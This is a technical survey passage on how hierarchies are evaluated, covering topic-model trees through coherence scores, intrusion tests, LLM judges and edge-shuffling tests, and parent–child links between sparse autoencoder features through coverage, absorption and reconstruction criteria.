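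Obscure words explain part of the disagreement. A topic of abbreviations from company earnings reports, beginning with "inc, 6mo, earns, otc", had an NPMI of 0.56, but workers rated it only 1.6 out of 3. The topic "city, mayor, state, new_york" had an NPMI of 0.09, but workers rated it 2.53 and all of them found the intruder. Parent–child coherence uses the same formula, so it may have the same bias and could score an edge between two topics full of jargon higher than the edge between Sport and Football.

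In *ProxAnn*, workers read a topic's top words and some of its documents, named the category, and then rated how well seven other documents fit it. A topic did well if these ratings agreed with the model's own probabilities for the documents. NPMI didn't help predict which topics would do well. Its correlations with the human results ranged from −0.18 to 0.01 on Wikipedia articles and congressional bills. These figures are rough because each collection supplied only 24 topics, but a good substitute for human judgment should have correlated more strongly.

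Language models did about as well as individual people. The topic rankings of Qwen-2.5-72B, one of the better models in the study, correlated with those of the workers at 0.21 to 0.48, compared with 0.09 to 0.41 for a single worker against the others. That standard is low, because the workers hardly agreed with each other about which topics in the bills were good. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, was close to useless. *ProxAnn* also points out that disagreement between readers is a sign of a bad topic, and a single simulated reader can't reveal that disagreement.

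NPMI and language models can rank the same word lists very differently. Zheng and colleagues used five methods to list ten words for each of 20 policy areas in the congressional bills, then asked GPT-5.1 to find an intruder word added to each list. The methods were their own model (LGNTM), a formula that weights words by how typical they are of a label (C-TF-IDF), and three topic models.

| Method | NPMI | GPT-5.1 found the intruder |
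|---|---|---|
| FASTopic | 0.129 | 78% |
| Labeled LDA | 0.051 | 27% |
| LGNTM | −0.002 | 100% |
| LA-ECRTM | −0.119 | 87% |
| C-TF-IDF | −0.176 | 67% |

Labeled LDA has the second-best NPMI but by far the worst intrusion score, possibly because its word lists are too generic. Its list for computer science, from another collection in the same study, begins with "use, system, network, propose, base, method, model". Such words often occur together in abstracts, but most of them would fit any technical subject, so an intruder doesn't stand out.

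### Language models as judges of edges

A language model can also judge the edges directly. *TaxCE* (2026) prompts a model with whole paths from the top of a taxonomy to a leaf. The model judges whether each path becomes more specific in a meaningful way, and whether at least one text in a sample supports it. Unlike the intrusion tasks, the specificity check depends on direction, since a path from Football down to Sport does not become more specific.

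*From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* (2026) tried common checks of this kind on six taxonomies. GPT-5.4-mini checked one node, edge or pair of siblings at a time, and the hierarchy score was the share of edges it did not flag as having the wrong parent. All six passed every check, so the checks couldn't show which was best.

All six taxonomies may have been good, but a judge that rarely rejects edges would also pass a bad one, and only testing it on a bad one can show whether it does. If GPT-5.4-mini accepted 95% of the edges in a shuffled tree, accepting 98% in the real tree would be very little evidence that the real tree is good.

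### When two scores disagree

Viegas and colleagues compared automatic scores with each other. They found weak to moderate negative correlations between NPMI and their own measures, Uniqueness and SHS, and concluded that the new measures capture properties that NPMI misses. That may be true, but the disagreement could also mean that one or both scores measure nothing useful, since random numbers would also disagree with NPMI. Agreement wouldn't show that the scores are useful either, because both could have the same bias toward obscure words.

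The correlations are also fragile because they come from a single model, c-CluHTM, whose NPMI and Uniqueness were close to the maximum on every dataset. When scores vary so little, small chance differences can determine how they correlate.

Agreement with people would be better evidence. Viegas and colleagues say their students' ratings, which favored c-CluHTM over hLDA, match the SHS results. But on all five collections the students saw, the topics within c-CluHTM's branches were farther apart than those within hLDA's. The ratings therefore support SHS only if larger distances within a branch are better, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they are. With only two models to rank, even a meaningless score would agree with people half the time.

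### Comparing a tree with known categories

When people have already sorted the documents into nested categories, researchers can check whether a model groups them in the same way. Zheng and colleagues did this with the congressional bills, which have 20 broad labels and 127 narrow ones, and with abstracts from the Web of Science, which have 7 broad labels and 33 narrow ones. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the two groupings are identical and averages 0 if one of them is random.

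| Model | Bills, broad | Bills, narrow | Web of Science, broad | Web of Science, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGNTM | 0.634 | 0.544 | 0.759 | 0.583 |
| TraCo | 0.309 | 0.287 | 0.319 | 0.320 |
| NGHTM | 0.108 | 0.146 | 0.162 | 0.168 |
| LDA | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.401 | 0.301 |

LGNTM scored far higher than the other models, but it learned from these labels. LDA's result is more informative because LDA doesn't build a tree. Zheng and colleagues trained it separately for each level, and it still scored about as well as TraCo and much better than NGHTM, both of which build hierarchies. The index compares groupings one level at a time, so a model can score well without getting any parent-child links right.

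Their other label-based score checks whether documents with the same broad label use similar child topics. LGNTM scored 0.420 on the Web of Science, TraCo 0.113 and NGHTM 0.053. Although this score sounds more like a test of the hierarchy, the calculation uses only the child-level topics and the human labels, so shuffling the model's parent-child edges afterward would leave it unchanged.

Much of LGNTM's lead also comes from the labels. When Zheng and colleagues removed the component that links each topic to a label, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.138, close to TraCo's. Removing the component that links the two levels only lowered it to 0.350.

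One could use the labels to test the edges by first matching each topic to the label whose documents use it most. An edge would count as correct if the parent topic's label were above the child's in the human scheme. With seven equally common broad labels, random edges would be correct about one time in seven. An edge counted as wrong might still only mean that the model had divided the subject in another reasonable way.

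Koltcov et al. used labeled collections to test whether a score can distinguish nested data from flat data. They trained hARTM with more and more topics, calculated the Renyi entropy each time, and looked for minima. They found one minimum for each of the two collections with flat labels and two minima for each of the two with nested labels. For the Web of Science, the minima were at 10 topics and at 36 to 42, compared with 7 and 33 categories in the human labels. For Amazon reviews, they were at 10 and 38, compared with 6 and 27.

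This is unusually direct evidence, since most scores assume that there is a hierarchy to evaluate. But it comes from only four collections, and one of the flat ones is a questionable example. That collection consists of posts from 20 newsgroups, and the method found no second level in it, even though the newsgroups' names already form a hierarchy, with rec.sport.baseball and rec.sport.hockey both under rec.sport. The method also didn't work for hLDA, and it estimates how many topics each level should have, but not which child belongs under which parent.

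### Checking a taxonomy without a reference

Wullschleger and colleagues propose two scores that need neither labels nor a correct tree. Both work on named concepts with short descriptions.

Concept Similarity Correlation (CSC) checks whether concepts with similar meanings are close together in the tree. It measures similarity of meaning by the cosine similarity between embeddings of the descriptions. The similarity of two concepts a and b within the tree is

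W(a, b) = 2 · depth of their lowest shared ancestor / (depth of a + depth of b)

If we put a root at depth 1 above Sport and Politics, Football and Baseball have a similarity of 2 · 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67, while Football and Politics have 2 · 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. CSC is the rank correlation between the two kinds of similarity over all pairs of concepts. It depends little on which concept in a pair is the parent. If Sport and Football swapped places, their similarity within the tree would still be 0.8.

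The other score uses textual entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from another. For the edge from appetizer to antipasto, the model takes a description of antipasto and estimates the probability that "antipasto is a type of appetizer" follows from it. A concept's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities along its path from the root, so a path with edges at 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The taxonomy's score is the average over all concepts. A mistake near the top counts more than one near the bottom because it lies on more paths.

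To test the scores, Wullschleger and colleagues damaged five existing taxonomies of medicine, food and verbs by moving between 2% and 32% of the concepts, along with everything below them, to random new parents. Both scores fell as the damage increased, and they tracked the share of correct placements well. An older score that compares only groups of leaves did not change when the moved concepts were higher in the tree. In a harder version, concepts moved only to nearby parents, which is closer to the mistakes that algorithms make. The entailment score still tracked the damage well, but CSC did worse.

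Scores depend heavily on the wording of the entailment test. The strict version requires the statement to follow from the description, while the lenient version only requires that it not contradict the description. A small example taxonomy scored 0.991 on the lenient test, and the worst of 10,000 sampled rearrangements still scored 0.941. The strict scores were 0.560 and 0.344. A terrible taxonomy can therefore score 0.94 on the lenient test, which is a reason to be wary of judges that only have to flag wrong edges.

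The same trade-off appears for individual edges. Wullschleger and colleagues mixed real edges with about as many random pairs of unrelated concepts. On the medical taxonomy, 85% of the pairs the strict version accepted were real edges, but it missed half of all the real edges. The lenient version accepted 98% of the real edges and nearly all of the random pairs.

Entailment should also expose reversed edges, but this experiment didn't test that because the false pairs were unrelated concepts, not reversed pairs. A model that only detected whether two concepts were related could have done well. A simple additional test would score every edge in both directions and count how often the true direction gets the higher probability, compared with 50% for guessing.

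Before the test can be applied to a topic hierarchy, someone has to name and describe each topic. A person or language model that has seen the tree may choose a name that hides a bad edge, such as "military bands" for a topic about music under a parent about the army. The scores also depend on which concepts are in the tree, and Wullschleger and colleagues don't expect scores for different sets of concepts to be comparable. The scores are therefore better suited to comparing two arrangements of the same topics than to comparing hLDA with TraCo. Wullschleger and colleagues also haven't compared the scores with human judgments.

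### Shuffling the edges

A permutation test shows whether an edge score is higher than chance would make it, using only the inferred tree:

1. Calculate the score for the real tree.
2. Keep every topic, its level and the number of children each parent has, but assign the children to parents at random.
3. Calculate the score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count how many shuffled trees score at least as high as the real one.

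If b of N shuffled trees do at least as well, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

Comparing the real tree with shuffled trees estimates how often random edges would score as well as the real ones. If none of 999 shuffled trees reaches the real score, p is 0.001.

Suppose Sport has the children Football and Baseball, and Politics has the children Elections and Courts. Each child has a similarity of 0.7 to its own parent and 0 to the other. There are six ways to give two children to each parent. The real assignment has a child affinity of 0.7, four have 0.35, and one has 0. The real tree is the best possible, but a random assignment would match it one time in six, so p can't fall below 0.17 and a tree this small can't pass the usual threshold of 0.05. With five parents and four children each, as at the third level of CATHY's tree, there are about 300 billion assignments, so size no longer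 prevents the tree from passing.

The test only makes sense for scores that depend on the edges, which rules out average topic coherence, average specialization and both label-based scores of Zheng and colleagues.

A real tree can easily outscore a fully shuffled one, because a full shuffle puts most children under unrelated parents. A harder test would swap children only between parents on similar subjects. If the real tree also scores higher than trees in which Football has moved to Television or Health, its edges capture finer distinctions between subjects.

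A tree's parent-child edges can score higher than random ones even if the collection isn't nested. Many algorithms build children by dividing up their parent's documents, so the children inherit some of the parent's words even when the division into subtopics is arbitrary. To test for nesting, one can fit a flat topic model to the collection, generate artificial documents from the model, and run the hierarchical algorithm on those. If the resulting tree scores as high as the one built from the real documents, a high score is no evidence of a hierarchy.

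None of the topic-tree studies described so far appears to report a full edge shuffle. The nearest equivalents are averages over wrong pairs, such as non-child affinity or the between-branch distances of Viegas and colleagues. These averages give the typical score of a wrong edge, but not how much the score of a whole random tree varies. Wullschleger and colleagues did move edges at random, but they did so to test their scores on taxonomies already known to be good.

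Zheng and colleagues used a shuffle to test whether their word lists helped a language model classify abstracts. They gave the model the lists as descriptions of the seven broad Web of Science labels. Accuracy was 69% with the lists, 64% with the label names alone, and 49% when each label had another label's list. The drop with swapped lists shows that the words themselves mattered, not just the longer prompt. Almost any study of topic trees could easily add the same comparison with shuffled edges.

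### Does another run give the same tree?

Most topic models start from random values, so two runs on the same documents can give different results. Viegas and colleagues ran c-CluHTM three times on each of three datasets and found no significant differences in any score. On WhatsApp reviews, for example, NPMI was 0.957, 0.958 and 0.963, and the SHS distance within branches was 0.250, 0.252 and 0.254. They concluded that the random start doesn't affect the method's performance.

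Their examples of matching topics from different runs show more variation. On travel reviews, the topics in both pairs were identical. On WhatsApp reviews, paired topics shared five or six of their ten words, and on computer science papers only three or four. One computer science topic included "object, logic, algebra" in one run and "pascal, java, python" in another.

None of these comparisons involves edges. Two runs could find the same topics and arrange them differently, with Football under Sport in one and under Television in the other. NPMI would be identical, because it scores each topic separately. Even a score averaged over hundreds of edges could be the same if the two runs had their bad edges in different branches.

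Comparing the trees themselves takes two steps. One first matches each topic in one run to its closest counterpart in the other, and then counts how many children have the same parent in both. This count also needs a random baseline. With five equally large families, about 20% of children would have the same parent by chance. If 70% do, the agreement beyond chance is

(0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.625

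Topics without a good counterpart should count as disagreements. Otherwise a model could look stable because only its few most obvious topics were compared.

With hLDA, even the number of topics varies between runs. Koltcov et al. ran it ten times with each setting on the Web of Science abstracts that people had sorted into 7 broad and 33 narrow categories. At the lowest value of the parameter that controls how concentrated topics are, it produced 482 to 652 topics on the second level and 1,751 to 2,242 on the third. They conclude that hLDA is too unstable for practical use.

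Raising that setting makes hLDA much more stable but no more accurate. At 0.5, all ten runs had two topics on the second level and two or three on the third. Agreement between runs can show that a tree doesn't depend on a lucky random start, but an algorithm can also make the same mistake every time.

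## How are parent and child features identified in a sparse dictionary?

A hierarchical topic model returns topics and the edges between them, but a standard sparse autoencoder returns only features, so researchers have to look for the edges afterward. *Tree SAE* mainly used dictionaries of 24,576 features, each with about 604 million ordered pairs. Even a rule that wrongly accepted one pair in 100,000 would produce about 6,000 false edges.

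Comparing the directions of two features doesn't help much in identifying them as parent and child. In a tree of subjects, a child topic shares words with its parent, so cosine similarity can detect the link. But an SAE adds up the decoder vectors of all active features, so if the parent is active too, the child only has to supply what the parent leaves out. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, give an example from a dictionary for images. The decoder vector of a feature for baked potatoes, taken alone, best matched the word "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. To name such features sensibly, they had to add the parents' vectors, in this case that of a feature for potatoes.

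Researchers mostly look for edges in the activations, because the decoder vectors of a parent and child can be nearly orthogonal. *Tree SAE* looked at pairs in which the supposed parent was active whenever the child was. The average absolute cosine similarity of their decoder vectors was 0.044 in one of the paper's own models and 0.060 in a standard SAE, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in the 768-dimensional space of the language model it studied.

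### Coverage and its variants

The simplest rule uses activation coverage:

coverage(p, c) = (inputs on which p and c are both active) / (inputs on which c is active)

For language models, an input is usually a token, which is a word or part of a word. If an apple feature is active on 1,000 tokens and a fruit feature is active on 900 of them, the coverage is 0.9. If the fruit feature is active on 10,000 tokens in total, the apple feature covers only 0.09 of them, so fruit looks like the parent. As with conditional probability for words, the direction depends entirely on which feature is more frequent.

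Masked cosine similarity also accounts for activation strength. It is the cosine similarity between the parent's and child's activations on the inputs where the child is active. Replacing every nonzero activation with 1 gives a binary version equal to the square root of coverage, so it ranks candidate parents in the same order as coverage. A scaled version multiplies the similarity by the ratio of the child's maximum activation to the parent's. *Tree SAE* compared the binary and full-strength versions, each with and without scaling. The unscaled binary version was best at finding pairs that passed the paper's own test, and the scaled full-strength version was worst.

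One reason may be that cosine similarity ignores overall scale. A parent active at 1% of its usual strength on all the child's inputs can score as high as one active at full strength.

Wittenmayer and colleagues instead weight each input by the strength of the child, a_c(x):

weighted coverage(p, c) = Σ a_c(x) over inputs where both are active / Σ a_c(x) over inputs where c is active

Suppose a child is active on four inputs with strengths 8, 6, 1 and 1, and the parent is active on only the first two. Plain coverage is 0.5, but weighted coverage is 14/16, or 0.875, which passes their threshold of 0.75. They chose this threshold by looking at the resulting hierarchies and taking the lowest value that avoided spurious children. This is a sensible way to get a readable graph, but it means the lack of obviously spurious edges isn't evidence that the method works.

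The choice of input also affects which features are identified as parents. Cows often stand in fields, so a field feature might be active in most of the photographs where a cow feature is active. Wittenmayer and colleagues avoid this by counting activations over small patches of each image, where the two features are less likely to occur together. Counting over whole images has the same weakness as counting words that occur in the same document, which can link topics that are merely mentioned together.

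### From pairs to a graph

A list of pairs that pass the threshold usually needs cleaning. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, calculated weighted coverage on 500,000 images with a stricter threshold of 0.9, and then applied several rules:

- They ignored features that were active on fewer than 20 images.
- They removed any part of the graph whose root had fewer than five descendants.
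- They removed features whose children made up at least 5% of the dictionary, or about 307 of 6,144 features.
- They removed edges that a longer path made redundant. If fruit is a parent of apple and apple of Granny Smith, the graph doesn't need an edge from fruit to Granny Smith.

The third rule is meant to remove features that are nearly always active and have no clear meaning, but it would also remove a meaningful feature general enough to have hundreds of children.

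For a standard SAE trained on embeddings from CLIP, a model that links images and text, these rules gave an average of 3,011 edges among 2,120 features. Trees with a total of 2,120 nodes can have at most 2,119 edges, and therefore many features must have had more than one parent.

*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues for evaluating a child's parents as a set. Its method accepts a set only if all its members are active together on enough of the child's inputs and their combined contribution to the reconstruction is closer to the child's than that of any smaller set or any other set of the same size. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve, which rules out copies.

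In one example from Shen and colleagues, a feature for appellants in lawsuits has three parents: one for appellate expressions, one for forms of the word "appeal", and one for the parties to a lawsuit. All three were active on 442 of the child's 484 tokens. Together they predicted the child's contribution with a score of 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.25 for the best single parent. A tree allows each feature only one parent, so it would have to leave out two of them. Shen and colleagues picked this example because its legal vocabulary is easy to interpret, so it may be clearer than most.

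### Trees built into the dictionary

Several newer SAEs encourage or impose a hierarchy during training. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each input from a small first group of features alone, then from a larger group that includes the first, and so on, so the earliest features tend to be the most general. A matching-pursuit SAE picks its active features one at a time, choosing each to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. Neither design specifies which feature is the parent of which, so researchers still have to infer the edges.

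Identifying parent and child features by whether they fire together can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the features are hierarchical. Grandien and colleagues got an empty graph when they applied their rules to the matching-pursuit SAE on CLIP. They think this is probably because, once this SAE has picked a feature, little is left for a similar one to explain, so parents and children rarely fire together.

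The expert-based design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) specifies the edges by giving each top-level feature its own small SAE, whose features are its children. Grandien and colleagues trained a version with 361 top-level features and 16 children for each, so it has 5,776 edges whatever the data. Shen and colleagues report that another design, HSAE, assigns each feature to the most similar one on the level above and leaves only the worst-matching 20% without a parent. The other 80% get a parent even if no candidate is suitable.

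### When a true parent stays silent

Coverage assumes that a general feature is active whenever a more specific one is, but training can make this false. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a feature for female names such as "Mary", "Lily" and "Jane". If the dictionary also has a feature for "Lily", reconstructing that name can take two active features, one for female names in general and one for what is particular to Lily. The SAE can reduce this to one by adding the female-name direction to the Lily feature. The general feature then represents female names except "Lily", an effect called absorption.

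After complete absorption, the female-name feature does not fire on any token where the Lily feature is active, so its coverage is 0 and the true parent fails the test. If the female-name feature still fires on 60% of those tokens, it also fails at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. Grandien and colleagues also describe a softer form of absorption, in which the parent still fires, but more weakly.

Absorption also changes the features' directions. Suppose the female-name direction and the Lily-specific direction are perpendicular and equally strong. Without absorption, the Lily feature contains only the Lily-specific direction, so its cosine similarity to its parent is 0 and its coverage is 1. With absorption, it contains both directions, so the similarity rises to 0.71 and coverage falls to 0. A child with low coverage may therefore have absorbed a more general feature if their decoder vectors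 are close. The two features could also just be similar, so one would have to check the inputs on which the general feature unexpectedly fails to activate.

The usual test for absorption uses the first letters of words because the right answer is known. Researchers train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to detect from the model's activations whether a word begins with a certain letter. They find the SAE features that best detect the same letter and count how often these features miss it. In the *Tree SAE* experiments, Matryoshka and Tree SAEs did better on this test than a standard SAE.

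### How much coverage would chance produce?

Suppose a feature is active on 20% of all inputs, independently of some other feature. It will then also be active on about 20% of the inputs where the other feature is active, so the expected coverage is 0.20. This share is the parent's base rate, and a coverage score means little without it. One can correct for it in the same way as for agreement between two runs of a topic model:

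coverage beyond chance = (coverage − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

| Supposed parent | Base rate | Coverage | Coverage / base rate | Beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense and unrelated | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Dense and related | 0.20 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 0.88 |
| Almost always active | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.33 |
| Rare and partly absorbed | 0.01 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the third parent would pass and the fourth would fail, although the fourth is much better evidence of a connection. Coverage divided by the base rate is the ratio inside the logarithm of NPMI. Like NPMI, it doesn't show which feature is the parent.

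Base rates matter most for dense features. In a dictionary of 24,576 features with 32 active per token, the average feature is active on 0.13% of tokens, so even a coverage of 0.1 would be far above chance for a typical parent.

A rare child can be matched to an unrelated parent by chance. If a child is active on only five tokens in the sample, an unrelated parent with a base rate of 0.20 is active on all five with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. Among 24,576 such children, about eight would be fully covered by chance. Requiring each child to be active on at least 20 inputs, as Grandien and colleagues do, makes such matches very unlikely.

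### False parents with perfect coverage

False parents can also arise for reasons other than chance, as two cases in *Tree SAE* show. The first is a dense feature that was active on 20% of the test tokens. Its decoder vector was close to the direction in which the model's activations vary most, and the researchers could see no common meaning in the tokens on which it fired. Yet most of its less frequent, interpretable child features had perfect coverage, so the coverage rule would count it as a parent of features on many different subjects.

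If the features were independent, coverage would be about 0.20, the dense feature's base rate, but it is 1. Something must therefore make the dense feature fire along with the others. It may respond to a broad property of the text that many specific features share. Dividing coverage by the base rate would not remove these edges, because the result would be 5, well above the value of 1 expected by chance.

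The second case is a feature for expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Three features had perfect coverage as its children. Two were active in similar contexts, one of them on "Monday", but the third was active on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was also weakly active on those words. Coverage counts any activation above zero, so these weak activations counted as much as the strong ones on "today".

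Both cases come from Tree SAEs, which allow a child to be active only if its assigned parent is. This restriction might itself create such pairs. If training assigned the political feature to the time feature, the political feature could fire only if the time feature was at least slightly active on party names. But the restriction can't be the whole explanation, because *Tree SAE* also found a pair of unrelated features with a coverage of 0.98 in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no such restriction.

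### The reconstruction condition

*Tree SAE* proposes a second requirement, that both features help to represent the child's concept:

S(p, c) = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

Here d_c and d_p are the decoder vectors of the child and parent, and d* is the direction of the child's concept in the model's activations. All three have length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity. Taking the smaller product means the pair scores well only if both vectors point toward the concept. Because d* is not known exactly, the researchers use the direction of a probe trained to distinguish the tokens on which the child is active from all others.

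If the time and Monday features are perpendicular and contribute equally to the concept of Monday, each has a similarity of 0.71 to d*, and the pair scores 0.71. If the time feature contributes nothing to the concept of political parties, that pair scores 0, however well the political feature represents that concept. In the actual data, the political feature had a much lower score than the two time-related ones. The dense feature also failed, because its similarity to the probes for ten of its supposed children was very low.

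The reconstruction condition is not enough by itself either. For the Monday feature's probe, the time feature had only the third-highest similarity in the dictionary. The second-highest belonged to a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", which is related to "Monday" by spelling but is not a more general concept. The coverage condition is meant to rule out such candidates. But a pair has to meet both conditions, so adding the reconstruction condition can't recover a true parent that absorption has kept from activating.

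### Testing the pairs on GPT-2 small

The main experiment compared Tree SAEs with standard, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs on the fifth layer of GPT-2 small. For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 parents from the more frequently active half of the features. They found children for these parents using masked cosine similarity and, in Tree SAEs, the built-in edges as well. They then trained a probe for each child and checked whether the parent's and child's decoder vectors were both among the five most similar to the probe.

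A randomly chosen parent would be among the top five of 24,576 features only about 0.02% of the time, so pairs that pass are very unlikely to be accidents. Failing is less informative, because a genuine parent could easily come sixth. The child will usually take one of the five places, which leaves four for its parent and any close siblings, near-duplicates or lookalikes such as the "Mon" feature.

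Tree SAEs had a substantially higher share of passing pairs than the other models with both methods of finding children. Their built-in edges did slightly better than the pairs found by masked cosine similarity. Tree SAEs also beat Matryoshka SAEs at dictionary sizes of about 6,000 and 49,000 features. *Tree SAE* reports that some of the built-in edges violate the reconstruction condition.

### A model trained toward its own test

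The comparison favors Tree SAEs because their training promotes both conditions. Their built-in edges always have a coverage of 1, since a child can't fire without its parent. This also prevents complete absorption between a feature and its assigned parent, which may help explain the good results on first letters.

The training objective promotes the reconstruction condition. Like a Matryoshka SAE, a Tree SAE must reconstruct each input from its first layer of features alone, then from the first two layers together, and so on. Consider a parent and a child whose decoder vectors are perpendicular and together reproduce the child's concept exactly. The standard objective gives this pair an error of 0 however the two divide the work. Requiring the parent to reconstruct the concept alone as well adds an error of

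1 − (d* · d_p)²

This is 1 if the parent contributes nothing, 0.5 if both contribute equally, and 0 if the parent contributes everything. Training therefore pushes the parent toward the child's concept. In the extreme case, the parent would represent the concept completely and leave nothing for the child, although a parent with several different children can't do this for all of them.

During training, Tree SAEs periodically take features that have been inactive for 10 million tokens and make them children of parents with a large accumulated error, which are often the parents that fire most frequently. This assignment does not depend directly on what the features mean. Later training has to make the child useful in its new position, which can produce a real specialization, but only after the edge has been set. High scores for such edges are therefore better evidence that the training worked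 than that GPT-2's own concepts form a tree.

A fairer comparison would use a test that no model was trained to do well on. For example, people could see only the inputs that activate each of two features and judge whether one feature is a special case of the other.

### Do sibling features differ?

*Tree SAE* reports that children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time on average, and concludes that they cover different cases of the parent. Children that were all active on the same tokens would probably represent the same thing.

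This suggests that siblings are not exact copies, but any two features in a sparse dictionary are rarely active together. In the two-layer Tree SAE with the fewest active features, about 6 of the 18,432 second-layer features are active on a typical token. Children picked at random from that layer would usually overlap very little, just as topics from unrelated subjects have high sibling diversity. The figure would be more informative if compared with the rate for random features with the same activation frequencies. Two siblings could also divide one concept between them without ever being active together, for example if one fired on "Monday" at the start of a sentence and the other fired on it elsewhere.

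### A test by a rival team

Shen and colleagues compared a Tree SAE with their own model, AG-SAE. Eight of the 24 known features in their artificial data had exactly one parent, and the Tree SAE found the right parent for two of those eight. However, it recovered only 10 of the 24 features, and a parent counted as correct only if the SAE had recovered both the parent and its child. Much of the failure may therefore come from unrecovered features rather than from wrong links between recovered ones.

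They also trained a Tree SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model than GPT-2 small, and checked whether a sample of its edges met three criteria. The parent–child dependence had to hold on new data, the child had to improve the reconstruction beyond its parent, and a language model given descriptions of the two features had to rate their relation as coherent. Only 18.75% of the edges met all three criteria, and about 23% met the last one.

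These results are much less favorable than those in *Tree SAE*, but they come from researchers who train a competing model toward criteria close to the first two checks. The third check is more independent, because neither team trained its model on a language model's judgments. The Tree SAE's low score on that check suggests that its built-in edges often fail to connect related concepts, at least with the settings Shen and colleagues used.

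## What do automatic tests show about hierarchies of dictionary features?

Most scores for topic trees have a counterpart for features, but each one loses something in translation.

| Test for topics | Counterpart for features | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Topic specialization: how far is a topic from the collection's average? | Abstractness: are the parent's inputs more varied than the child's? | The comparison with the whole collection. A feature that fires on unrelated inputs looks general. |
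| Parent–child coherence: do the top words occur in the same documents? | Similarity of the inputs that activate the two features most | The evidence from word counts. The result depends on the model that measures similarity. |
| Sibling diversity: do siblings have different top words? | Sibling co-activation: do siblings fire on different inputs? | The link to meaning. Any two features of a sparse dictionary rarely fire together. |
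| None | Joint activation: does the parent fire, and how strongly, on each input where the child fires? | Nothing |

Joint activation has no real equivalent in topic trees because most hierarchical topic models automatically place a child's documents under its parent. A standard SAE doesn't enforce this, so it is worth checking whether a parent feature fires when its child does.

Grandien and colleagues combined these ideas into a protocol for graphs of features. The edges in these graphs run from general to specific in a broad sense, so tennis can be a child of sport, and tennis racket a child of tennis. The protocol has seven requirements, each with its own score. In the formulas, a_f(x) is the activation of feature f on image x, and e(x) is the image's embedding, the list of numbers that a vision model computes for it.

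| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| A feature represents one understandable concept. | Monosemanticity: M(f) = Σ a_f(x) · a_f(y) · cos(e(x), e(y)) / Σ a_f(x) · a_f(y), over all pairs of images x and y |
| A child is more specific than its parent. | Abstractness: 1 if M(parent) < M(child), otherwise 0 |
| Siblings belong together. | Sibling similarity: mean of cos(ē_i, ē_j) over all pairs of siblings, where ē is the weighted average embedding of the 20 images that activate a feature most |
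| An active child implies an active parent. | Activation implication: share of the child's active images on which the parent is active |
| The parent is at least as strongly active as the child. | Activation dominance: share of images with both active on which a_parent(x) ≥ a_child(x) |
| An active parent usually comes with an active child. | Refinement frequency: share of the parent's active images on which at least one child is active |
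| Parent and child activations rise together. | Conditional correlation: rank correlation between the parent's activation and its most active child's, over images with at least one active child |

Activation implication is the same as activation coverage. Abstractness is the least obvious of the seven. Suppose photographs of the same fruit have a similarity of 0.9 and photographs of different fruits 0.7. A feature that fires equally on apples, bananas and pears then has a monosemanticity of about ⅓ · 0.9 + ⅔ · 0.7 = 0.77. The apple feature has a higher monosemanticity, 0.9, so the edge from fruit to apple scores 1 on abstractness.

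### Mostly two levels

Grandien and colleagues compared six kinds of SAE with about 6,100 features each. One was a plain SAE, which keeps the 64 strongest features on each image. They also tested the matching-pursuit and expert-based designs and two Matryoshka SAEs. One Matryoshka SAE nests dictionaries of increasing size, while the other always uses the whole dictionary but has to reconstruct each image from its 64 strongest features, then from the 128 strongest, and so on. The sixth kind, EWG-SAE, comes from *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization* (Li and Ren, 2025). It divides the dictionary into groups with different sparsity penalties to reduce absorption.

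They trained every kind on three encoders, the models that turn images into numbers: CLIP, DINOv2 (which learned from images alone) and Gemma-4 E2B (a language model that also accepts images). They linked features with a weighted coverage of at least 0.9, except in the expert-based SAE, whose edges are fixed. The table describes the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Top-level features are on level 1.

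| SAE | Features in the graph | Parents | Children per parent | Features on level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2,120 | 225 | 13.4 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 15.8 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 17.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 4.5 | 1,147 |
| Expert-based | 6,137 | 361 | 16.0 | 0 |

Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity has many features below the second level. On DINOv2, however, it differs less from the plain SAE than the paper's summary suggests. In the nested-sparsity SAE's graph, 16% of the features were on level 3 or deeper (315 of 1,976), compared with 12% in the plain SAE's graph (102 of 833).

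The numbers of features and edges hardly changed between training runs, and Grandien and colleagues conclude that the structures don't depend much on the training process. But, as with topic trees, runs with similar counts can still have different edges.

Even the plain SAE had sensible structure, with a graph that covered about a third of the dictionary and scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity. It did worse on joint activation because parents often fired without any of their children, and the activation strengths of parent and child were poorly matched. EWG-SAE was no better. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries did better on joint activation, but its monosemanticity and abstractness were around the random level.

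The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity produced the most convincing examples. One feature for birds had children for different kinds of bird, including a chicken feature with its own children for roosters, hens and eggs. The bird feature also had a child for angels, presumably because of their wings. Another parent joined swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which placed different things close together because people call them all "pool". A topic model can similarly group unrelated meanings of "bank".

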